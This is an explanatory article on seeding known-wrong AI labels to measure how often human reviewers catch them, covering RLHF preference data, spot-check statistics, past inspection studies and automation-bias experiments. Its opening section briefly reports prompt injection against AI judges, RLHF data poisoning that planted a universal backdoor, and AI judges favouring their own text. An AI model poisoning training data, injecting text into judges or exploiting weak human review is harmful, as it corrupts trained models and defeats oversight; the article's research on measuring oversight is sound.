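# Seeding known errors to measure how often human reviewers catch wrong AI labels

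## What is error seeding, and why test the people who check AI labels?

Error seeding measures how well an inspection works. Someone plants a known number of mistakes in the material, hides the list of them from the inspectors, and counts how many the inspectors report. The share they report is an estimate of the share of real mistakes they would report. Software engineers took up the method in the 1970s, and it applies just as well to the newer job of checking the labels that AI systems assign to data.

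A reviewer is a person who looks at a label from an AI system and accepts, rejects or corrects it. A seeded error is a label known to be wrong that is placed, unmarked, among the ordinary AI labels. The case for seeding errors rests on how developers use AI labels and how much confidence they draw from a fairly small amount of checking.

### How AI labels train other models

Many of these labels record a preference between two answers that a language model gave to the same prompt. The prompt, the answers and the mark showing which answer is better make up a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the marks. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. The modeled probability that the first answer is preferred to the second is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring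 answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Under either method, a wrong mark swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so training pushes the model toward the worse one.

Human marks are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a model, the AI labeler, do the marking. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the AI's probability of picking one answer over the other replaces the human probability, and the later steps stay the same. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that a language model had judged half of the DPO pairs for OLMo 3, an open model family, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated the pairs for Tulu 3, another. The labeler's preferences seem to carry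 over to the trained model. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favoured, DPO moved Tulu's choice toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14), although the preference data contained almost no brands. The size of the effect is approximate because Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the pairs.

An AI labeler can be wrong even when no one has interfered with it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested language models as judges on an accuracy classification task. Across three prompt designs, the models were right on 96% to 97% of all items but only 62% to 66% of the ambiguous ones. With the plainest prompt, 359 of the 406 errors were on ambiguous items.

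Some errors also consistently favour certain answers. Studies reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found that the order of the answers affects AI judges, and that they favour text they generated themselves. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human rater's score as the true reward plus noise that averages to zero, R*(x) + ε, and an AI rater's score as the true reward plus a fixed bias, R*(x) + δ(x), for instance toward long or confident answers. The formula for human raters leaves out the biases that people share. Noise mostly cancels over many pairs, but bias remains, and training maximises it along with everything else in the score.

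The other cause of wrong labels is tampering. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on the security of AI judges, including attacks that inject text to make a judge pick the attacker's answer. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes work by Rando and Tramèr in which limited manipulation of RLHF data left a universal backdoor in the trained model, a trigger that gets past its safety measures. So a labeler that is right 99% of the time may still be unsafe to train on if someone deliberately chose its errors.

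### The spot-check and its hidden premise

Nobody reads a whole preference dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) counts 272,898 pairs in the one for Tulu 3, which would take about 9,000 hours to read at two minutes a pair. A second AI could read them all, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), all the judges were wrong on the same 17% to 32% of items in each test set with graded scores except one, where the figure was 64%. The median of three language models never beat the best single judge.

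In a spot-check, people review a random sample of labels and judge the whole batch by it. The reviewer usually sees the label, sometimes with an argument for it. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the notes that programmers write for AI coding agents, the second reviewer saw each label with an AI-written reason, opened the evidence, and marked the label correct or incorrect.

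Suppose 1,000 of the labels in a batch of 100,000 AI-labelled preference pairs, or 1%, are wrong, and a reviewer checks 300 pairs drawn at random. Each pair drawn has a 99% chance of being correctly labelled, so the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong label is therefore about 95.1%. In general, with error prevalence p and n checked labels, the claimed detection probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer can use this calculation to say that 300 checks give 95% confidence of exposing a labeler this bad.

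The arithmetic gives the chance that the reviewer sees at least one wrong label. It equals the chance of detection only if the reviewer rejects every wrong label they see. There is little room for misses, because the sample holds only three wrong labels on average, and about 15% of samples hold exactly one, so detection then depends on a single decision. A reviewer who approves everything detects nothing, yet the formula still gives 95%. For reviewers who catch some errors and miss others, the true chance of detection lies between 0 and 95%, and calculating it requires knowing how often they miss.

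### Four outcomes of a review

Each decision falls into one of four cells. A correction counts as a rejection, since the reviewer has refused the label as it stood.

| | Reviewer rejects the label | Reviewer accepts the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is wrong** | Catch | Miss |
| **Label is right** | False rejection | Correct acceptance |

The catch rate, s, is the share of wrong labels that reviewers reject, and the miss rate is 1 − s. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct labels that reviewers reject. Both rates matter, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate and be useless. Psychologists who study people watching for rare signals faced the same problem. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, calls the percentage of correct detections an incomplete index of behaviour because it ignores false alarms.

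An ordinary spot-check shows only how many labels the reviewer upheld and how many they rejected. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments in US rulemaking, one member of the team reviewed AI labels with the label in view and upheld 97 of the 102 on which a decision was possible. The paper describes this as verification, not blind re-annotation. The five rejections show that the reviewer was willing to disagree, but nobody can tell how many of the 97 were missed errors without knowing which labels were wrong. Seeding plants labels known to be wrong, so the reviewer's misses can be counted. Clean controls are labels known to be right and planted in the same way, and they make it possible to count how often the reviewer rejects a correct label.

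### Why agreement says little about the catch rate

Spot-checks commonly report how often the reviewer agreed with the AI. When the reviewer accepts or rejects labels, agreement is the share accepted, (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s), where p is the share of AI labels that are wrong, f is the share of correct labels the reviewer rejects, and s is the catch rate, the share of wrong labels the reviewer rejects. Because s is multiplied by p, the catch rate barely affects agreement when errors are rare. If p is 1%, a reviewer who catches every error has an agreement rate only one percentage point lower than a reviewer who catches none, assuming both have the same f.

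Suppose exactly three of the 300 sampled labels are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those three and agrees with the AI 99% of the time. A reviewer who accepts everything agrees 100% of the time and is right 99% of the time, because the AI is. A third reviewer, who rejects three correct labels and accepts all three wrong ones, also agrees 99% of the time, so you can't tell this reviewer from the perfect one by agreement rate alone.

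Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, an audit of rule-based programs that label the logs of AI agents. One author reviewed 90 logs with the automatic labels in view and confirmed every label on 67 of them in a single step. For the label recording whether the agent's final answer was correct, agreement was 67 out of 67, all from those one-step confirmations. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a perfect 1.00. The label seems to have been accurate, since two annotators who worked blind later agreed with it on all 40 logs they labelled. But a reviewer who clicked through without reading would have produced the same 67 confirmations.

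Another label in that audit recorded whether the agent had double-checked its tool. Raw agreement was 82.7%, but kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer had found no double-checking in 75 of the 81 comparable logs, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time, more often than the real program did, without detecting any double-checking.

Some agreement statistics allow for rare labels, and *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports three of them for this reason. They help when the human labels independently, but not in accept-or-reject review, because a reviewer who accepts everything returns the AI's labels unchanged and so gets a perfect score on any measure of agreement.

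One response is to hide the AI's label altogether. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) did so on the grounds that accept-or-reject review "anchors the human to the LLM's prior decisions". *IncompeBench* (2026), a test set for music search, had three annotators listen to 385 sampled items without seeing the model's verdict. Hiding the label is a better check where there is money for it, but when the human and the AI disagree, someone still has to decide which of them was wrong. In the *Dynamic Capability Scoping* study, the same expert did this in a second pass, with the AI's justification in view. The expert therefore still had to decide whether to overrule the AI on the disputed items, which are the ones that matter.

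### From radar screens to gold questions

Concern about inspectors missing rare things dates back to the Second World War. British airborne radar observers hunting U-boats over the Bay of Biscay missed a growing share of the blips as a watch went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy in his laboratory version of the task fell by about 10% within half an hour.

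One remedy was to add false signals. In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) gave US Army trainees up to 12 false signals an hour, but made them visibly different from real ones because they were meant to stimulate the trainees. SAGE, the American air-defence network, went further and showed its operators artificial aircraft. Because the system controlled these aircraft, it could also estimate how well each operator was doing.

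Gerald Weinberg applied the idea to software in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). He proposed planting random errors in a program, which he called "bebugging", and using the rate at which the programmer found them to estimate the rate for unknown errors. He conceded that bugs are harder to fake convincingly than blips. Harlan Mills at IBM soon adapted the proposal to estimate how many bugs remain. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 real ones, their catch rate is 75%, which suggests about 40 real bugs in all, with 10 not yet found. Airport X-ray screening now uses a related method called threat image projection.

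Requesters on online work platforms deal with people of unknown skill and motivation, as Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) stress in their survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*. One way to check these workers is to mix in questions with known answers, which is crowdsourcing's variant of error seeding. Several crowdsourcing terms are easy to confuse with seeded errors. The table shows how they differ, mostly using the answers Mercury (correct) and Venus (incorrect) to the question "Which planet has the shortest year?"

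| Kind of item | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gold item | An entrance quiz shows the two answers, unlabelled, and the organiser already knows that Mercury is right | Labelling skill |
| Honeypot | The same unlabelled pair turns up, unannounced, among 200 ordinary pairs in a paid job | Labelling skill and effort during real work |
| Attention check | An item carries the instruction "Please select the first option" | Whether the worker is reading at all |
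| Seeded error | The pair arrives with an AI label marking Venus as the better answer | Whether the reviewer overrules a wrong label |

A "gold item" is any item whose answer the organiser knows in advance. The planet pair in the last row is therefore still a gold item, but it now has a wrong label attached.

A planted item's resemblance to ordinary work affects how well it tests reviewers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good gold item needs an answer that is certain and the same format as the items around it. With 90 paid annotators, they compared gold items of this kind, chosen from real preference data, with instructed attention checks. They split the annotators into those who got every planted item right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining items.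 The gap was wider with the gold items, so they better separated careful labelers from careless ones.

The annotators in that experiment, however, chose between answers without seeing an AI's verdict. To reject a seeded error, a reviewer must both notice it and be willing to overrule the AI. Someone who would pick Mercury unprompted may still approve Venus when the AI's label and a fluent explanation support it, and a high score on gold items is not evidence that they would reject it.

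## How often do reviewers reject wrong labels when they are tested?

In experiments where the organisers knew which answers were wrong, reviewers rejected between about 20% and 80% of the wrong ones. The studies differ in their material, the people they tested and what they count as a catch, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the study's design.

### Emissions figures attributed to an AI

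The experiment closest to label review used tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) hired 2,784 online workers in the United States and showed each of them ten tables. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker had to mark correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 its purchased electricity, and Scope 3 other emissions along its value chain.

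The researchers wrote the table readings by hand, rather than taking them from an AI, and seeded them with the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task in earlier work. They knew the correct values because experts had already annotated the tables.

How often workers did so depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error in the supposed AI reading | What it takes to notice | Catch rate |
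|---|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | Comparing the figure with the table | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or scope | Finding the right cell | about 77% |
| A figure that breaks the labelling rules | Understanding the rules | 31% |

Workers could see the rules in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. The unweighted average over the four error types is about 67%, if wrong year and wrong scope count as separate types. That average would badly mislead anyone whose labeler mostly broke the rules. Each rate also comes from very few tables, because no worker saw more than seven errors, so different tables might have given rather different rates.

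One of the tables suggests that deference to the AI does not explain the 31%. The AI's reading for the company BlackBerry was correct, but seeing this required knowing the difference between market-based and location-based Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% of workers accepted the reading, which is hardly what one would expect if they trusted the AI too much. Many of those who rejected it seem not to have understood the question well enough to judge either way.

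Beck and colleagues also had half the workers type in the right value whenever they marked a reading wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to supply a value rejected fewer readings. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct readings. Effort is the obvious explanation, because clicking "correct" ended the task, while clicking "incorrect" meant going back to the table for another number. The researchers suggest addressing this by having one group judge the readings and another correct those marked wrong.

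Beck and colleagues' analyses gave different results on whether the requirement changed overall accuracy. In the simple comparison of groups, accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.028). In the regression, which controls for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy did not change. This discrepancy matters less than it may seem, because accuracy, like agreement, is a poor measure of the catch rate when errors are rare. Four of the seven readings they scored for each worker were wrong, but in a batch with 1% wrong labels, a requirement that made reviewers less likely to reject labels could raise accuracy while letting more errors through.

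The chance of a bonus made no consistent difference to workers' accuracy. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the job. The bonus was small and most workers could expect to miss it, so this is weak evidence about incentives in general, but it fits the idea that the workers were already trying and that the hard tables were too difficult for them. First impressions had no clear effect either. Workers who began with three correct readings performed about as well on the next seven tables as those who began with three wrong ones.

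Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view caught more errors. They also rejected more correct readings, but were more accurate overall. The link held in the regression, though it is still a correlation because attitudes can't be assigned at random. The workers who had skipped the survey, more than half the sample, performed much like those who favoured AI. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers who build AI systems probably like them more than most people do, and so may miss more errors when they check the output themselves.

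The experiment had no group that read the tables without seeing the AI's answers, so we can't tell how many of the workers' misses came from seeing those answers.

### Census coders and dependent verification

Beck and colleagues took most of their hypotheses from decades-old work on the same problem at statistics offices. Census offices turn written answers, such as job descriptions, into category numbers. They call this coding, and a second person checks the first person's work.

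Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, distinguishes two ways of checking. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's code and decides whether to keep or change it. In independent verification, one or more other coders code the same answer without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final code. Accept-or-reject review of AI labels is dependent verification with a machine as the first coder.

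Checkers in the dependent scheme tended to leave wrong codes unchanged, and Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that 50% of wrong codes would remain after checking. Some evidence for this rule came from a 1967 study of the 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of schedules. The study treated their majority answer as correct, or an expert's decision when all three disagreed, and compared it with the codes before and after verification.

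In one of the four subsamples, the first coders made 19 errors in 1,147 cases on an easy variable, the person's relationship to the head of the household. Verification reduced these to 9, a drop of 53%. On a hard variable, the person's industry, which took a three-digit code, the first coders made 80 errors in 548 cases. Verification reduced these to 53, a drop of only 34%. Even the skilled coders found industry difficult. All three agreed on 86% of the industry cases, whereas they disagreed on only 5 of the 1,152 cases for the household variable.

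Census staff had made these errors in their ordinary work, and the skilled coders found them afterwards by recoding. The errors were therefore realistic, but the correct codes are less certain than they would be if the errors had been planted. Lyberg concedes that the method probably exaggerates the failure of dependent verification, because it counted the checker as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had chosen the same code.

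The figures also differ from a catch rate, mostly in ways that lower them. A checker who rejected a wrong code but replaced it with another wrong one got no credit, and any correct code that a checker changed to a wrong one would have added to the remaining errors. Mistakes that everyone shared raise the figures, because a wrong code that the skilled coders also chose would have counted as right. A later expert review that Lyberg cites found the agreed code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases in occupation coding. So 53% and 34% are best read as rough indications of the share of errors a checker removes.

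Sweden more or less took dependent verification for granted until it learned of evaluation results from the US Census Bureau. The Bureau had used three independent coders for its 1960 census, and by 1970 it had switched to a cheaper version that used the third coder only when the first two disagreed. By 1986, Statistics Sweden had also largely replaced dependent verification with independent verification, although the independent method cost more and took longer.

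One argument against the change came from mortality coding, the classification of causes of death. Suppose the instructions assign code 111 to a diagnosis but require 123 when a second diagnosis is also present. Two careless coders may stop at 111 and outvote a careful one who read on. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders override good ones in this way and rejected the hypothesis, though Lyberg thought it must happen sometimes. Lyberg reports no catch rate from the American work, so the numerical evidence has to come from the Swedish figures.

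Lyberg also concluded from the rule of thumb that if checkers remove half the errors regardless of their skill, an office should put its best people on the first coding and its weaker ones on the checking. Coders with a 10% error rate would then leave 5% after checking, while the usual arrangement, in which coders with a 20% error rate work first, would leave 10%. Managers resisted the idea. Lyberg's advice depends on a checker's skill making no difference to the catch rate, and evidence from medicine suggests that it makes a good deal of difference.

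### Teachers with the answer key in front of them

The emissions tables and census codes were hard enough that even a reviewer who tried could miss errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tried to remove that difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a preregistered experiment published in PNAS Nexus. In it, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

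Each teacher's error was the distance between their final mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off. With the harsh mark, teachers were off by an average of 1.58 points when they thought an AI had given it and 1.38 points when they thought a colleague had. After statistical controls, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error under the colleague's label. With the lenient mark, the average errors were 1.81 points for the AI and 1.93 for the colleague, too close to tell apart.

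These results don't give a catch rate, because an average gap of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark completely and half left it alone, or that everyone moved it halfway. On average, about half the original error remained after review by professionals who had the answer key on the page. Some teachers may have left a generous mark on purpose, since several wrote afterwards that marking has to allow for illness, learning difficulties or a child's circumstances at home.

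Even with the harsh mark, most of the remaining gap also appeared when the mark was attributed to a colleague, and the AI label added a modest amount. This effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves good with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these subgroups because some intervals overlap. If the pattern is real, though, the staff an organisation would probably pick to oversee an AI system are not especially inclined to overrule it.

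### Doctors who received wrong advice

The lowest rates come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks), which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

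| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so an evaluation that used only correct suggestions would have missed the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to choose the right category. The right-hand column is slightly stricter than a catch rate because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category counts as a failure.

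Two more recent trials used advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

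The physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those given flawed advice did so in 76.1%. Blinded doctors also scored diagnostic reasoning more broadly, and the averages were 84.9% and 73.3%. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so these overall figures understate the effect of the flawed advice. If the flawed-advice group also got 90.5% right on those three cases, it got only about 62% right on the other three.

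Even that is an imperfect catch rate, because it includes physicians who never opened the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. A physician who reached the right diagnosis without looking at the AI's advice did not catch an error in it. Reviewers of AI labels have to look at the label, so a catch rate taken from this trial might well be too high for them.

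Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias among 72 AI-trained physicians. The design was similar, with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the average of three other language models' verdicts, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The second group reasoned significantly better. This kind of warning can only help when the other models do not make the same mistake, and AI judges often make the same mistakes.

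Studies of natural errors report better results. *For the record*, which reviews voice technology in clinics, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers added no errors, they removed nearly nine-tenths of the original ones. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a medical model called AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, and the researchers concluded that doctors overseeing the model mostly identified them. But the cardiologists reported these hallucinations themselves, so any they overlooked would be missing from the count.

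### Bugs planted in OpenAI's training data

The study that comes closest to testing the people who rate answers for AI training is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which looked at computer code. The researchers selected questions and answers from the company's RLHF data where ChatGPT had replied mostly in Python. They paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into each answer and describe it. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly.

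A second contractor from the same pool then reviewed the altered code and wrote a critique of it. Another contractor compared the critique with the original description of the bug to decide whether the reviewer had caught it. This is a demanding test, because the reviewer has to name the particular fault, not just sense that the answer is poor.

The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The paper shows the human catch rate as a bar in a chart but doesn't print the number, so only the ranking can be reported exactly. The models are long out of date, but the reviewers were the people OpenAI relied on to train ChatGPT.

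McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why they fell short. They attributed most of the shortfall to short reviews that raised few points, then to gaps in knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They did not list deference to an AI verdict, which was hardly possible because the reviewers saw the code without a label.

The paper also describes running CriticGPT over ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors looked again with the critique in view, and in 24% of those cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. Dividing 6 by 24 would not give a catch rate, because the two percentages describe different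 sets of answers. CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers for the first, and nobody had planted errors in either set.

### What moves the rate most

The type of error has made a larger difference than anything else researchers have varied. The emissions workers' catch rate was 51 percentage points lower for broken rules than for misspelt figures, although the same people checked both in the same afternoon. The Swedish checkers' rate was 19 points lower for a hard variable than for an easy one. A bonus and a good or bad first impression of the AI had almost no effect, and the AI label on the teachers' harsh mark shifted the result by less than a third of a point out of ten. A catch rate is therefore almost meaningless unless the reader knows which types of error were tested.

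Expertise is the next factor, with a gap of about 26 points between the least and most experienced radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. But the expertise has to be in the material being checked. Training in AI did not stop the Pakistani physicians from following bad advice, nor did advanced degrees stop the Greek teachers. Lyberg's proposal to give the checking to the weaker coders therefore looks unwise, at least where the checker can see the first answer.

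Reviewers also reject fewer wrong labels when they see the AI's answer first, though few of these studies isolate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without it, a comparison the emissions study lacked. The same review notes that adding an explanation to the AI's output does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation. OpenAI's contractors were given no verdict and still missed bugs that the models found, so hiding the answer will not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see an error.

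Errors were common in all the experiments that planted them. Four of the seven scored emissions readings were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions that followed the first ten, half the cases in the flawed-advice trials, and every mark the teachers saw. An AI labeler that people are seriously considering using may get only one label in a hundred wrong, and reviewers may be less attentive when errors are that rare.

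These studies provide almost no evidence about preference labels. None of them showed reviewers two answers with an AI's mark on the worse one and counted how many overruled it. The OpenAI study used data from the right source, but its reviewers looked for a fault in a single answer. Reviewers can check an emissions figure against a table, but a preference mark often depends on a guideline about what makes an answer better. That makes it more like the broken rules, which workers caught 31% of the time, than the misspelt figures, which they caught 82% of the time. Whether reviewers would catch so few swapped preference marks is a guess until someone plants some and measures the rate.

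## How is a catch rate estimated, and how many seeds does it take?

If reviewers reject 28 of the 40 seeded errors they see, their estimated catch rate is 28/40, or 70%. The harder questions are how far the true rate might be from 70% and whether one figure can describe every reviewer and every kind of error.

### The interval around 28 out of 40

Another 40 seeds would probably have given a different count. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, allows for this by treating each seed as an independent trial in which the reviewer has the same chance, s, of rejecting the label. The interval includes every value of s that fits the result reasonably well. Reviewers would catch 28 or more of the 40 seeds only 2.5% of the time if s were 53.5%, and 28 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if s were 83.4%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 53.5% to 83.4%, so these reviewers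 might miss anywhere from one in six wrong labels to almost half.

| Seeds shown | 95% interval if reviewers catch 70% | Highest plausible miss rate if they catch all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% to 88% | 13.9% |
| 40 | 53% to 83% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 60% to 79% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 65% to 74% | 0.75% |

Quadrupling the number of seeds only halves the width of the interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, calculated how many cases are needed for a given precision. For a true rate of 70%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points takes 78 cases, 5 points takes 320, and 2.5 points takes nearly 1,300. A true rate of 90% takes fewer, about 40 cases for 10 points and 145 for 5. These figures are for recall, the share of true cases that a text classifier finds, but a catch rate is the same statistic for a human reviewer.

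The interval in most textbooks, s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n), gives a similar answer for 28 out of 40 but is unreliable when reviewers do well. In Anglin's simulations with high rates and fewer than 50 cases, this supposed 95% interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it has zero width when every answer is right, so 20 out of 20 would imply a true rate of exactly 100%. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the usual justification for the formula.) They prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no data. For 28 out of 40, Wilson gives 55% to 82%. The exact interval is slightly wider than it needs to be, but that seems acceptable in a safety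 argument, where too much confidence is a worse mistake than too little.

The last column of the table covers a reviewer who misses no seeds. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n seeds is (1 − m)^n. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect score on 20 seeds is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 15% by the rule, or 13.9% by the full calculation. A claim that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of errors requires about 300 seeds with no misses. One miss among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

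### Reviewers who reject too much

Clean controls expose a reviewer who catches all 40 seeds by rejecting every label. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a worker near the opposite extreme, who marked almost every website in a rating job as G. The worker labeled 99.9% of the G sites correctly but under 1% of the X sites. In a collection of mostly G sites, that worker's overall error rate would be very low.

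The same interval calculation applies to clean controls. A reviewer who wrongly rejects none of 40 could still have a false rejection rate of up to about 7%. Ordinary labels can narrow that range if errors are rare. For example, if 1% of ordinary labels are wrong and the reviewer rejects 5% of all ordinary labels, the false rejection rate must be between about 4% and 5%, whatever the catch rate. But this requires already knowing that errors are rare, which is usually what the spot-check is meant to find out.

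Signal detection theory can use both rates to measure separately how well a reviewer tells right labels from wrong ones and how readily the reviewer rejects labels. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that the theory applies to any task in which people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart, and reviewing labels is such a task. In the theory, each label gives the reviewer an impression, of varying strength, that something is wrong. Wrong labels give stronger impressions on average, but some right labels give stronger impressions than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects a label when the impression passes some threshold.

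Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. If f is the false rejection rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then d′ = z(s) − z(f) and c = −(z(s) + z(f))/2. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
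|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Reviewer B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Reviewers A and B are almost equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, but B has a much higher catch rate because B is more willing to reject labels. In a sample of 300 labels with three errors, B would catch 2.7 errors on average and wrongly reject about 30 correct labels, while A would catch 2.1 errors and wrongly reject about six correct labels. Claremont Graduate University's online tutorial *Signal Detection* gives the example of an observer with a 90% hit rate and a 30% false alarm rate, whose d′ is only 1.81. As a reviewer, that person would catch as many errors as B but would be noticeably worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

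The distinction matters most when someone wants to improve a poor catch rate. Reviewer A might catch more errors if told to reject whenever in doubt, whereas a reviewer with a low d′ needs training or better reference material. The emissions workers who had to type in a corrected figure rejected fewer wrong readings and fewer right ones, which looks like a change in criterion. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the theory to a similar job, using two online experiments to test how the design of information affects people's ability to validate what an AI has extracted. However, only s matters for the detection probability of a spot-check, measured at the threshold the reviewer actually uses.

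If a reviewer catches every seed, d′ is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (catches, misses, false rejections and correct acceptances), which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. With only 20 seeds, the estimate is still very rough.

### Differences between reviewers

A pooled rate of 70% could come from six reviewers who each catch 70% of errors, or from four who catch 95% and two who catch 20%. In the second team, no reviewer's rate is close to 70%, and whether a wrong label is caught depends mostly on who reviews it.

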